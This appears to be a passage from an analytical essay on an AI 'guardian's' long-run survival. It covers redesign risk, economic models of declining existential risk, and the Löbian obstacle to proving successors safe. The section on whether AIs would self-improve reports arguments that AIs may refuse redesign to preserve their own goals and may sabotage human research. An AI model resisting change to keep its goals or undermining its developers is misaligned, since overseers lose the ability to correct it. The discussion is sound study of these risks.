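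Replacing one large change with a hundred small ones lowers a guardian's total step risk only if each small change has less than a hundredth of the large one's risk. That might be the case if the guardian can check and reverse each change before making the next.

### Waiting for a safer redesign

Example B keeps the step risk fixed however long the guardian waits. In practice, more testing might make a redesign safer, but the guardian would bear the state risk of its old design during the testing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares a similar choice to risky heart surgery. The patient has a small risk of dying each day without the operation, and this risk "relentlessly accumulates". The operation could add many years of life, but the patient might die during it. If the patient waits, a better surgeon may become available, but the patient may die first.

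Bostrom cites Binder's (2021) simple model of this choice, in which the best time to act is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Suppose a guardian has a state risk of 0.01% a year. It has designed a much safer successor, but switching now carries a 10% step risk, and each further year of testing cuts that risk by a tenth. The guardian should wait about 44 years, until the step risk is about 0.1%. The combined risk of waiting and switching is then about 0.5%, compared with 10% for switching at once.

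Bostrom finds that waiting longest is best when safety improves slowly but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting gains little. In many of the cases Bostrom considers, the best strategy is to develop the new system quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A guardian could do something similar by building a successor quickly and testing it for a long time before handing over control.

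The lengths of Bostrom's pauses don't apply to a guardian, because they come from a calculation about the lives of people who already exist. Those people have about 40 years left on average, so they lose a lot by waiting. A guardian with a state risk of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average and could spend far more time on testing.

A guardian's designers also should not copy Bostrom's standard for an acceptable gamble. In the simplest version of his calculation, superintelligence would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so launching it would increase life expectancy if its chance of killing everyone were below 97%. By the same reasoning, a redesign that cut a guardian's state risk to a quarter would increase its average lifetime at any step risk below 75%. Ten such redesigns, each with a 74% step risk, would raise the average lifetime by nearly half,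 but the guardian would have only about one chance in 700,000 of surviving all ten. Average lifetime is a poor measure of a guardian's safety because a tiny chance of an immense lifetime can outweigh near-certain failure.

### When threats keep growing

These calculations assume that a design's state risk stays constant while the guardian keeps that design. But its state risk rises if new threats appear or rivals become more capable. In Example B, a guardian that never redesigned itself would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. If its state risk doubled every thousand years, that figure would drop to about 2,500 years.

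Growing threats do far more damage to the plan of improving fast and then stopping. After 14 redesigns, the guardian would have an even chance of lasting nearly two trillion years if threats stayed constant, but only about 30,000 years if the state risk doubled every thousand years from then on.

To keep up, the guardian would need another redesign every 2,000 years, because each one cancels two doublings. With a fixed step risk of 0.1%, the risk from these redesigns alone would leave the guardian only an even chance of lasting about 1.4 million years. The astronomically long survival in Example B therefore depends on threats no longer growing. A guardian could try to stop their growth by suppressing dangerous technology, as the AI Nanny would. If it can't, its redesigns must become safer for it to have a good chance of lasting even a billion years.

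### Would a capable AI choose to change?

Even if a redesign would make civilisation safer, a guardian might refuse it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to see the danger of improving itself would have good reason not to. An improved AI threatens the original much as a superhuman AI threatens people, because it may have different aims and would be better at achieving them. The more usual view is that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this view.

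Salib's main example is an AI that makes paper clips and wants to build a more capable successor. Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If each system's goal is to maximise the paper clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. The original could try to avoid this by training the successor on a shared measure of success, so that both get credit for the same paper clips. But AI systems often learn a goal that was only correlated with success in training. The original may value bending metal into paper-clip shapes, while the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The original would then consider the successor a failure, even though it makes more paper clips.

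This kind of error has occurred in experiments. Salib describes an AI that was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half of them were useless.

An AI can't easily copy its learned goals into a new system, because they are spread across billions of numbers that neither it nor anyone else knows how to interpret. It could make exact copies of itself, but if each copy cares about its own output, the copies become rivals. Faster hardware is a safer way to improve, though Salib thinks even running much faster might change an AI's priorities. An AI also couldn't change gradually and count on going back if its goals drifted, because by then it would prefer the new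 ones, as Salib notes in a shorter version of the paper.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on which of three abilities it gains first: improving itself, seeing the danger of doing so, and aligning an improved version with its present goals. Salib works through all six possible orders:

- If the AI sees the danger before it can do either of the other things, it waits until it can align its successors.
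- If it can improve itself first and sees the danger next, it makes some improvements and then pauses until it can align its successors.
- If it can align its successors before it sees the danger, it never needs to pause. It improves itself as soon as it is able to.

Salib thinks AIs will most likely learn to see the danger first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment. To improve itself deliberately, an AI needs some understanding of its own goals and of how a better system's goals might differ. Alignment should come last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off around human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

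AI systems that can explain the danger already help people build new AI systems, as the Forethought paper on intelligence explosions describes. This suggests that understanding the danger isn't enough to make a system hold back. It isn't a direct counterexample to Salib's argument, though, because that argument is about AIs that pursue their own goals and are free to refuse.

A guardian that refused every doubtful redesign would avoid a lot of step risk. But the AI in Salib's argument resists redesign to protect its own goals, and if those goals differ slightly from protecting civilisation, refusing to change preserves the mistake. A guardian with the right goals should accept being replaced by anything that would protect civilisation better. Salib allows that an AI might willingly give way to a successor perfectly aligned with its own priorities.

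The guardian also faces state risk for as long as it holds back from improving itself. If it never learns how to align a successor, it stays with its old design and eventually fails. Salib writes that an AI that had solved alignment could improve itself without risk. However, a real solution might leave a small chance of error with each improvement, which is step risk.

The most serious practical objection is that others may not hold back. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim similarly argues that AI systems should refuse to build more capable ones, partly because they would be building their own replacements. But Manheim concedes that companies could retrain or punish systems that refused, and that AIs might fail to coordinate, as people have. The groups that move fastest are likely to take the least care. A commenter on Manheim's post imagines an AI reasoning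 that if it refuses to build its successor, "some other company's AI will forge ahead anyway".

Salib expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, because they might be able to inspect each other's code or predict the behaviour of exact copies of themselves, and at first there may be only a few of them. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building something more capable. Another commenter on Manheim's post reports that in a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, the misaligned AIs basically refused to improve themselves because they didn't think they could control the result. People played the AIs, so the exercise shows that the argument can persuade people but is weak evidence of how AI systems would behave.

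Competition could also make it riskier for a guardian to refuse a dangerous redesign than to accept it. Turchin expects a young AI that is still competing with its creators and other AIs to make revolutionary changes to itself because it urgently needs more capability, but thinks many such AIs would fail in the process.

A guardian may be able to limit both risks by changing carefully. One commenter on Manheim's post guesses that an AI as good at research as the best humans could find ways to improve itself while keeping its values mostly intact. It could study its own program, and it would know that the method used to create it can produce an AI like itself. This care would slow it down, so it would have to stay ahead of less careful rivals or agree on limits with them. The commenter thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. That might get a guardian through the first race, but unless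 it gains the power to stop new rivals from appearing, it will have to keep its lead for as long as it exists.

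## Models of a civilisation whose risk declines

In Examples A and B, the guardian's risk fell by assumption. Economists have built models in which risk falls because people choose to give up more consumption for safety as they grow richer. These models describe whole societies rather than guardians, but they show what has to be true for a cumulative hazard to stay finite.

### Consumption against safety

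Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, splits the economy into two sectors. One produces consumption goods. The other produces safety, which covers anything from laboratory protection to nuclear treaties. The hazard rate is

h = k × C^ε / H^β,

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output and k is a constant. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard by about ε per cent, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β per cent.

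Suppose society always puts the same share of its workers and scientists into safety. Both sectors then grow at the same rate, so the hazard's path depends on which exponent is larger. If β is larger, the hazard falls exponentially and society has a positive chance of surviving forever without raising that share. If the exponents are equal, the hazard settles at a constant. If ε is larger, the hazard grows without limit.

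Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger than β. Over the past century, world output and technological danger have both grown many times over, while the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen from almost nothing. If β were larger, the danger should have shrunk. He infers the comparison from broad trends because he couldn't find good data on safety spending.

A society with ε above β can still survive if it keeps moving people out of consumption and into safety, provided ε is not too far above β. Population growth enlarges both sectors, which raises the hazard because ε exceeds β, but it also produces more research, which makes safety work more effective. If s is the percentage by which output per person eventually grows for each 1% of population growth, survival requires (ε − β)/β to be less than s. Published estimates put s between about 0.5 and 2. If s is 0.5 and ε is 0.75,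 β has to be above 0.5. Otherwise the hazard keeps rising even with nearly everyone working on safety, and society could contain it only by letting consumption fall until life was no longer worth living. Aschenbrenner regards this case as surprisingly possible.

In the main simulation, ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. The risk is about 0.1% a year today, rises for a long time and then falls exponentially. The chance of surviving forever is 19.3%. If the population grows by 2% a year instead of 1% for thirty years, that chance rises to 20.8%, because people sooner become rich enough to care about safety. Yet even hundreds of years later, an observer would see only that faster growth had made the world more dangerous. An observer can't tell from the early part of a record whether the risk will eventually fall or keep rising forever.

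### Why richer people buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later paper with the same title, reduce the problem to a single choice. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and let x be the share of it that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous products or by paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

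h = k × A^α × x^β.

Better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same, so α is positive. The model also assumes that β is larger than α, so people could always lower the hazard by holding their consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. If β were no larger than α, even that would not lower the hazard, and catastrophe would be certain unless consumption fell to zero.

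How much people choose to give up depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is above 1, as it is in most estimates, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

A planner who weighs consumption against survival gives up consumption until the last sacrifice costs as much as the risk it removes. At that point

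β × h × V = C^(1−γ),

where V is the value of civilisation's future and C is actual consumption. If γ is above 1, V levels off while the right-hand side shrinks as people get richer, so h has to shrink too. With γ at 1.5, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to one over the square root of consumption. In everyday terms, another luxury hardly matters to people who already have plenty, but they still have their whole future to lose.

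The hazard then falls exponentially, at a long-run rate of

(β − α)(γ − 1)g / (β + γ − 1),

where g is the growth rate of technology. The cumulative hazard is therefore finite. This holds however heavily the planner discounts the future, so nobody in the model has to care much about distant generations.

If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls as 1/t, just too slowly for endless survival. If γ is below 1, people always find more consumption worth some danger, and the hazard settles at a positive level. With γ at 0.5 and the other numbers from the simulation below, they would accept a 0.5% risk every year forever.

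The simulation sets α at 1, β at 2 and γ at 1.5, with technology growing by 2% a year and a discount rate of 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report a chance of about 65% of surviving forever, counting from today. Their equations give this path:

| Years from now | Risk per year | Share of possible consumption given up | Consumption compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% | none | 1 |
| 25 | 0.18% | none | 1.6 times |
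| 125 | 0.11% | 71% | 3.5 times |
| 325 | 0.045% | 97.5% | 17 times |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | over 99.99% | 3,600 times |

Economists call a rise and fall like this a Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution, which may increase as a country industrialises and decrease once it is rich. People in the simulation keep getting richer, but they eventually forgo almost everything their technology could produce.

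How fast the hazard falls also depends on how fast technology grows. Suppose technology grew like a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially. With the same α, β and γ, the hazard would fall like t^(−k/5), so k would have to be above 5 for the civilisation to have any chance of surviving forever. If technology grew like the fourth power of time, the hazard would still approach zero, but eventual catastrophe would be certain. If technology stopped growing, the hazard would stay at a fixed positive level.

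### Would faster progress help?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that when the danger comes from having a technology, speeding up progress usually improves the chance of long-term survival, because society passes through the same levels of technology but spends less time at each one. This reduces the total hazard if it was finite. If it was infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, but a permanent one might make it finite. In their simulation, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of surviving forever by about 0.7 percentage points.

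The argument requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. The paper gives a counterexample in which safety measures improve on their own timetable, so that the hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. The total hazard is finite if A grows a little more slowly than (1 + t), but infinite if it grows a little faster. A guardian could likewise reduce its chance of surviving forever to zero by improving its abilities faster than anyone improves the methods for checking them.

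### When developing the technology is the danger

The danger may instead come from developing a technology, which makes it a step risk. The economist Charles Jones studied this case in *Life and Growth* (2016), using a model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "Russian roulette". In this model, every advance of a given proportion in technology carries the same risk, however quickly it happens, and a society that stops advancing faces no risk.

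Jones's planner buys safety by stopping. If γ is above 1, further growth eventually isn't worth the gamble. The best stopping point is

A = ((k + γ − 1)/k)^(1/(γ−1)),

measured in multiples of the consumption level at which life is just worth living. Suppose that k is 0.01, which makes the risk of each doubling of technology about 0.7%, and γ is 2. The planner stops at 101 times that level. A society that starts at twice the level has about a 96% chance of getting there, and is then safe forever.

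The two models disagree when γ is exactly 1. In Jones's model, the planner still stops eventually, though at the extremely high level of e^100, and society has about a 37% chance of surviving. In the model where people buy safety but technology never stops growing, catastrophe is certain. If γ is well below 1, Jones's planner never stops, so catastrophe is certain there too.

Jones's 2024 model of AI risk has essentially the same structure, and he uses it to study how much AI development is worth its danger. In both models, slowing down without stopping changes nothing, because the same gambles happen later. Jones's model is a version of the plan to improve and then freeze, and it allows endless survival only because he assumes no lasting state risk after the freeze.

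Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend the model by letting the hazard depend on the speed of development, S:

h = k × A^α × S^ζ × x^β.

If x is fixed and ζ is 1, doubling the speed of development doubles the yearly risk but halves the time society is exposed to it, so the total risk stays the same. Faster development is safer overall if ζ is below 1, while slower development is safer if ζ is above 1, perhaps because people can finish one experiment before starting the next. Jones's result that society should stop depends on ζ being exactly 1. For any other value, stopping is never best, because society can make the risk of each advance as small as it likes by moving very fast or very slowly.

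When people can choose how much consumption to give up and technology grows at a steady rate, the equations have the same form as before, except that α + ζ replaces α. Society can survive forever if γ is above 1 and β is larger than α + ζ. It never stops developing new technology, but it takes so much more care over each advance that the step risks have a finite sum.

Even here, a brief acceleration can lower total risk. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, it does so whenever ζ is below 5, provided people have already begun giving up consumption for safety. But the threshold is this high only if one safety measure protects against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but safety equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. A guardian's general knowledge about safe design might protect all its redesigns, but the guardian would still have to test each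 successor.

### Thorstad's challenge to existential security

Ord hopes humanity can reach "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. *The Precipice* puts the risk over the next century at one in six, so risk would have to fall a long way to reach that condition.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad first calculates the value of reducing risk when each century has the same value v and the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which at a 20% risk equals the value of only four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever r is. A cut of a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, because the people it saves soon face the same danger again. Even cutting the risk from 20% to 2% in every future century would add the value of only 45 centuries.

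Now suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls permanently to q. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·v·(1 − q)/q.

The first term can't exceed f × v, so any large value has to come from the second, which is large only if q is tiny and N is small. If q is 0.01% and the danger lasts two centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth the 160 centuries mentioned at the start. The same cut is worth 82 centuries if the danger lasts five centuries, about 27 if it lasts ten, about 3 if it lasts twenty, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty.

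Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life follows, the person should do a lot to survive the weekend. If it lasts a year, survival is so unlikely that making the year pleasant is a better use of effort.

People who think present risk is high therefore need a reason to expect it to fall soon and very far. Ord suggests that humanity may acquire civilisational virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that the likely improvements are too small. If the whole world united, a government that already answered to 5% of the world's people would answer to at most twenty times as many. For India or China, which each have over 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold, whereas cutting risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. Greater patience has limits too, because voters might reject a government much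 more patient than they are.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) also considers the settlement of other planets. Settlements would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only about one in 10,000 over the next century. A few colonists on Mars probably couldn't stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. A civilisation spread across many light years might have time to prepare for a disaster approaching from another star, but spreading that far would take millennia.

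Thorstad considers the economic argument one of the best for thinking the danger is temporary, but has three objections to Aschenbrenner's version. First, consumption drives the hazard in that model, whereas the most feared dangers, such as hostile AI and engineered diseases, come from technology. Second, safety research can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one would be a bad idea. Third, countries tend to spend too little on safety because everyone shares the benefits.

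The objection about consumption doesn't apply to the later model, because the hazard in it depends directly on technology. The point about dangerous safety research still applies, since giving up consumption can only lower the hazard in that model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their results about speeding up progress.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, so none of this refutes the case for a guardian. But his calculation implies that, to end the danger, a guardian would have to arrive within a few centuries and cut the risk roughly two-thousandfold without adding much risk of its own.

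### Is a low risk really so strange?

One reply is that today's risk is unusually high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural causes have less than one chance in 870,000 of wiping out humanity in a given year, or about 0.01% per century. A fall from 20% per century to that level would return the risk to what it was for nearly all of human existence. Thorstad's two-thousandfold drop then seems less far-fetched, and it would be more surprising if the risk stayed at 20% for many centuries.

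This reply makes a low future risk more plausible, but it doesn't explain how humanity would get there. Risk used to be low because nobody could build nuclear weapons or design pathogens, and people are unlikely to forget how. The safe past is as consistent with a permanent danger from modern technology as with a temporary one.

Risk could also fall without people becoming wiser or more patient. Cheap detectors and good air filtration could protect people from engineered diseases, and treaties against dangerous weapons might hold for much longer if AI systems enforced them. But a technology that makes people safer this century will keep risk low in later centuries only if it also works against weapons that nobody has yet invented, or if something prevents their invention.

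Other replies rely on uncertainty. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-certainty that humanity will never bring the risk close to zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. If someone gives even a 1% chance to the risk falling to one in 100 million per century after two dangerous centuries, then cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 16,000 centuries in expectation.

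That seems a good answer to Thorstad's argument about value, but it doesn't help a guardian's designers much. A 1% credence can justify spending money on reducing risk, but it means the chance that the guardian will last forever is at most 1%. Even existential security would not be enough for endless survival if the risk stayed at a constant low level.

### What carries over to a guardian

Much of the economic work explains why people would choose to pay for safety. A guardian whose only aim was to protect civilisation wouldn't need that motive. In the simulation with a 65% chance of survival, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year. If people instead kept their consumption at its present level from today and put all further growth into safety, the hazard would fall by 2% a year, and the chance of surviving forever would be about 95%.

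But this result holds only if β is larger than α. If they were equal, the same sacrifice would leave the risk at about 0.1% a year, and the chance of surviving forever would be zero. The economics can be used to predict how much effort a society would make, but it assumes that the effort works, which is the main thing in dispute about a guardian.

There is little evidence on β. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a rough estimate that it is at least 87 at present levels of spending, compared with the 2 in the simulation. They base this on estimates by Shulman and Thornley of how much governments could reduce catastrophic risks by spending $400 billion over a decade. If β were 87 at every level of spending, the hazard would eventually fall by about 1% a year. But the estimate is based on the first small sacrifices, when society may still have cheap and effective measures available. Reducing a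 risk from one in a million to one in a billion could be far harder, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their exercise gives no reason to think β is constant.

They also offer a more concrete account of how safety spending might work. Each unit of consumption has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and the safeguards against it all have the same chance of failing, independently of one another. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten would then both fail one time in a hundred. With the simulation's γ and growth rate, this version gives a long-run fall of 1% a year. The result depends mainly on the assumption of independence, because a common-mode failure could disable every safeguard at once.

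Even their more general results, which drop the particular formulas, assume that the hazard would go to zero if society devoted everything to safety, which rules out a risk floor. Suppose the true hazard followed the path in the table plus an extra one-in-a-million chance each year that no spending could remove. After a thousand years, the extra risk would still be less than 4% of the total, so it would be very hard to detect. But it would reduce the chance of lasting a million years from about 65% to about 24%, and the chance of lasting forever to zero.

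The starting level of risk is uncertain too. Both simulations begin near the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year, which Ng considers at least ten times too high. If every yearly risk were a tenth as large, the chance of surviving forever would rise from 19% to about 85% in Aschenbrenner's simulation and from 65% to about 96% in the later one.

The biggest difference between these societies and a guardian is that people in the models become safer by consuming less, which cannot kill them, while a guardian becomes safer largely by redesigning itself, which can be fatal. The closest match is the model in which developing a technology is dangerous, with x^β standing for the share of a redesign's danger that remains after the guardian has checked it. For the guardian to survive an endless series of equally dangerous redesigns, that share must shrink towards zero fast enough for the risks of all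 the steps to have a finite sum. More effort will achieve this only if the guardian's checks keep getting more reliable, even as successors become more capable than the system that checks them.

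## Can a guardian prove that its successor is safe?

A mathematical proof is the most reliable check available. If the guardian could prove each successor safe before handing over control, its step risks might stop accumulating.

### A billion self-modifications

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study how a self-improving AI could keep its goals, made an early case for proofs. He argued in a forum comment that if each self-modification has an independent chance of corrupting the AI's goals, however well the earlier ones went, corruption becomes nearly certain over a billion modifications.

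An AI that modifies itself a billion times will almost certainly fail at some point unless the risk per modification is extremely small. If the risk is one in a million, its chance of getting through all of them is about one in 10⁴³⁴. At one in a billion the chance is 37%, and at one in a trillion it is 99.9%. Testing alone could hardly show that the risk is as low as one in a trillion, and even that risk, if it never fell, would make failure certain over an endless series of modifications.

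Yudkowsky gave the reasoning more fully in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a forum post from June 2013 introducing a paper he had written with Marcello Herreshoff. He argues that statistical testing doesn't suit changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the AI's goals. A proof is as strong as its axioms, the assumptions it starts from. If the axioms are true, the billionth proof is as trustworthy as the first. If an axiom is false, many of the proofs may be worthless, but the AI takes that risk only once. A 1% chance that the axioms are wrong adds about 1% to the total risk, whether the AI modifies itself ten times or a billion times.

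Yudkowsky has in mind proofs for only certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages of development, beginning with changes made inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. He doesn't claim that these proofs would make an AI perfectly safe.

In the forum debate about this research, one supporter imagined a person whose brain runs as a computer program and who tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes, checking each one with careful but ordinary reasoning. The supporter expected this person to end up with very different values or stop functioning. The alternative was that the person would work out how much confidence each change required and make far fewer than a billion. The supporter knew of no way except formal proof to become confident enough about most of the changes. The case is speculative, but it shows how much Yudkowsky's argument depends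 on the number of changes, and the guardian in Example A needs only 24 redesigns in its first billion years.

### Would the risks fall anyway?

One commenter in the 2013 debate pointed out that the risk doesn't have to be negligible at every step. If it is 0.01 for the first modification, 0.001 for the second, 0.0001 for the third and so on, the total is less than 2%. The arithmetic is right, since these risks add up to about 1.1%.

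Another participant asked why the risks would fall if they were independent. They might fall if the modifications were far apart and humanity or lesser AIs solved many problems in between, but this participant thought that so much help and so much time were both unlikely. It also seemed absurd to this participant to suppose that anyone could know enough about either to justify such probabilities. Independent risks can differ in size, so they could fall over time, but something has to make them fall. The first commenter offered only an analogy with China's economy, which was stagnant for a long time and later grew much more dependably. An AI's hold on its goals might likewise become more stable. The analogy is weak because an economy can recover from a bad decade, whereas a guardian's failure is irreversible.

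In another thread, a critic of Yudkowsky's argument objected that a bug the original designers miss need not survive a billion modifications, because the fourth or tenth generation may fix it. The reply was that this depends on where the bug is. If it affects how the AI judges changes to itself, the AI may mislabel bugs, leave this one in place and introduce more. The critic answered that this was possible but not certain, so near-certain failure doesn't follow from compounding alone.

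The critic is right about that, but a system is more likely to repair flaws in its abilities than in its goals. A commenter in the same thread argued that errors that make a system less effective may get corrected along the way, since being effective is useful for almost any goal. Errors that replace one goal with another don't get corrected this way. The AI could learn what its designers originally intended and still keep its new goal.

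Someone else argued that flaws of this kind can't be independent from one modification to the next, because the AI's way of judging changes either has a flaw that keeps causing trouble or doesn't. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shared flaw that ruins one redesign in ten, and that without the flaw every redesign is safe. The first redesign then has a 0.1% risk. If every redesign carried its own independent 0.1% risk, the guardian would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 of them. If the risk came from the possible shared flaw instead, its chance would be 99%. Ten safe redesigns would also lower the probability of the flaw from 1% to about 0.35%. But if the flaw ruined only one redesign in a million, ten safe ones would barely change its probability.

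The same commenter thought the risk might fall quickly if the AI used its growing computing power to make each modification more secure, though "that strategy would have to come from somewhere". An AI might instead accept a one-in-10-billion risk with each modification to avoid spending more computing power on safety. That would give it about a 10% chance of failing over a billion modifications and a 63% chance over 10 billion.

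### A quantity that never falls on average

Another critic agreed that the risks must not accumulate, but thought this could be prevented without formal logic. The critic suggested finding a measure of how well things are going that never falls on average.

A second participant worked this out with a civilisation that controls some share of the universe's resources. Let X(t) be its share at time t, where 0 is nothing and 1 is everything. If X ever reaches zero, it stays there. Now suppose the civilisation has a strategy for which the expected value of X at any later time, given what it knows now, is at least as high as its present value. Mathematicians call such a quantity a submartingale. The chance of survival then follows in three steps:

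1. At any later time, the expected value of X is at least X(t).
2. X is never more than 1, so its expected value can't be higher than the probability that X is above zero.
3. The probability that X is still above zero at that later time is therefore at least X(t).

Since X can't recover from zero, the same bound applies to the probability that it never reaches zero. A civilisation that starts with 98% of the resources has at least a 98% chance of lasting forever. For an AI, X would measure some quality that reaches zero only in a catastrophe.

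The participant who gave this derivation objected that it mostly restates the problem. It describes a civilisation whose risks don't add up to certain failure, but doesn't explain how to become one. The mathematics supports this objection. Let X be the guardian's chance of never failing, given everything known so far. New information may raise or lower X, but on average leaves it unchanged, so X meets the condition. X also starts above zero exactly when the guardian has some chance of surviving forever. Any guardian that could last forever therefore has a quantity of this kind, whether or not anyone can calculate it.

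The condition is also more demanding than it looks. Suppose X starts at 0.9 and each redesign raises or lowers it by 0.1 with equal probability. X then has a 90% chance of reaching 1 before it reaches 0. Once X is at 1 it can't rise, so the condition rules out any chance of a fall, which means the guardian must by then be perfectly safe.

The critic defended the idea as a guide to design. An AI might take a risk only if it expected to learn enough to reduce its later risks by a similar amount. This rule is sensible, but a sceptic couldn't see where the basic statistical guarantees would come from, because evidence from one setting may not apply in another. A guardian that followed the rule would still need a reliable way to estimate both the risk and the value of what it would learn.

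### Why a guardian can't simply trust its own axioms

The same critic thought ordinary program verification might be enough. The AI could require every proposed change to come with a safety proof. This would block some safe changes that nobody could prove safe, but the critic didn't think that was much of a restriction.

Supporters of Yudkowsky's research replied that this was their starting point, and that the trouble comes later in the chain of successors. If each AI builds the next, the first can't examine the program of the millionth, which doesn't exist yet and would be too advanced for it to understand. It needs a general reason to believe that every version will build only safe successors. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict what someone much cleverer than you will do.

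Suppose a guardian takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It designs a cleverer successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The guardian can't predict what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will prove each action safe before taking it. To conclude that those actions are safe, the guardian needs to know that whatever follows from T is true, and it can't prove this from T.

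Löb's theorem limits what a guardian can prove about a successor that reasons from the same axioms. If a consistent set of axioms includes basic arithmetic, it can prove "if S is provable from these axioms, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. The guardian could therefore show that the successor's proof of an action's safety was reliable only if the guardian could already prove that the action was safe. It would have to do all the successor's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor.

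The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true". Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true".

1. If L is provable, then the fact that L is provable is also provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
2. L together with the fact that L is provable implies S. So if L is provable, S is provable too.
3. By assumption, if S is provable, then S is true. So if L is provable, S is true.
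4. But that is exactly what L states, so these steps have proved L. L is therefore provable, and by step 3, S is true.

The axioms are enough to carry out this whole argument, so they prove S, whatever S is. If they could prove that all their own proofs were reliable, they could prove that 0 = 1. A guardian that used them could also prove that releasing a deadly pathogen was safe. Adding a principle of complete self-trust to the guardian's axioms would therefore make its proofs worthless.

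Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle. Nik Weaver, a mathematician, gives a simpler version in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013). A machine builds an assistant that uses the same axioms to prove theorems for it. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence the machine needs. The machine can't act on the report until it gets the full proof and checks it line by line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out. It has the same problem with its own reasoning if it can show that a proof exists but the proof is too long to write out.

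### Running out of axioms

A guardian can prove that a successor with weaker axioms is reliable. T₀ is the basic set of axioms, T₁ is T₀ plus the principle that everything T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. A guardian that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, which can trust one that uses T₈. After ten redesigns the successor has only T₀, and it can't approve a successor of its own this way.

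Over a finite period this may hardly matter. A guardian could start with T₁₀₀₀ as easily as with T₁₀, and the best plan in Example B needs only about 165 redesigns to prepare for 10¹⁰⁰ years. A guardian could even start with all the numbered systems combined, then decide at its first redesign how many more to allow by choosing its successor's level. But every such chain ends, because a countdown through whole numbers can't go on forever. The last guardian would have to keep its design, and any constant state risk would eventually be fatal.

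### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that "tile", meaning that they approve successors much like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Tiling Agents*, a wiki entry, describes trust between such agents as a formal proof that every later agent's conclusions will be true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper shows that technical methods can avoid the Löbian obstacle, including in some partly known environments without chance events. However, its extension to uncertain environments is very crude, and it leaves open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

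New information can lower a probability, though it can't undo a valid proof, so a successor that looked 99.99% safe yesterday may look dangerous today. A real agent also has too little time to search for the best possible successor, but Yudkowsky thinks that accepting any successor that is good enough is too weak a rule.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who also worked at Yudkowsky's institute, described the opposite danger, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point. It proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. A guardian that trusted its successors too easily could postpone dealing with a threat forever, even though every version had proved that a later one would deal with it.

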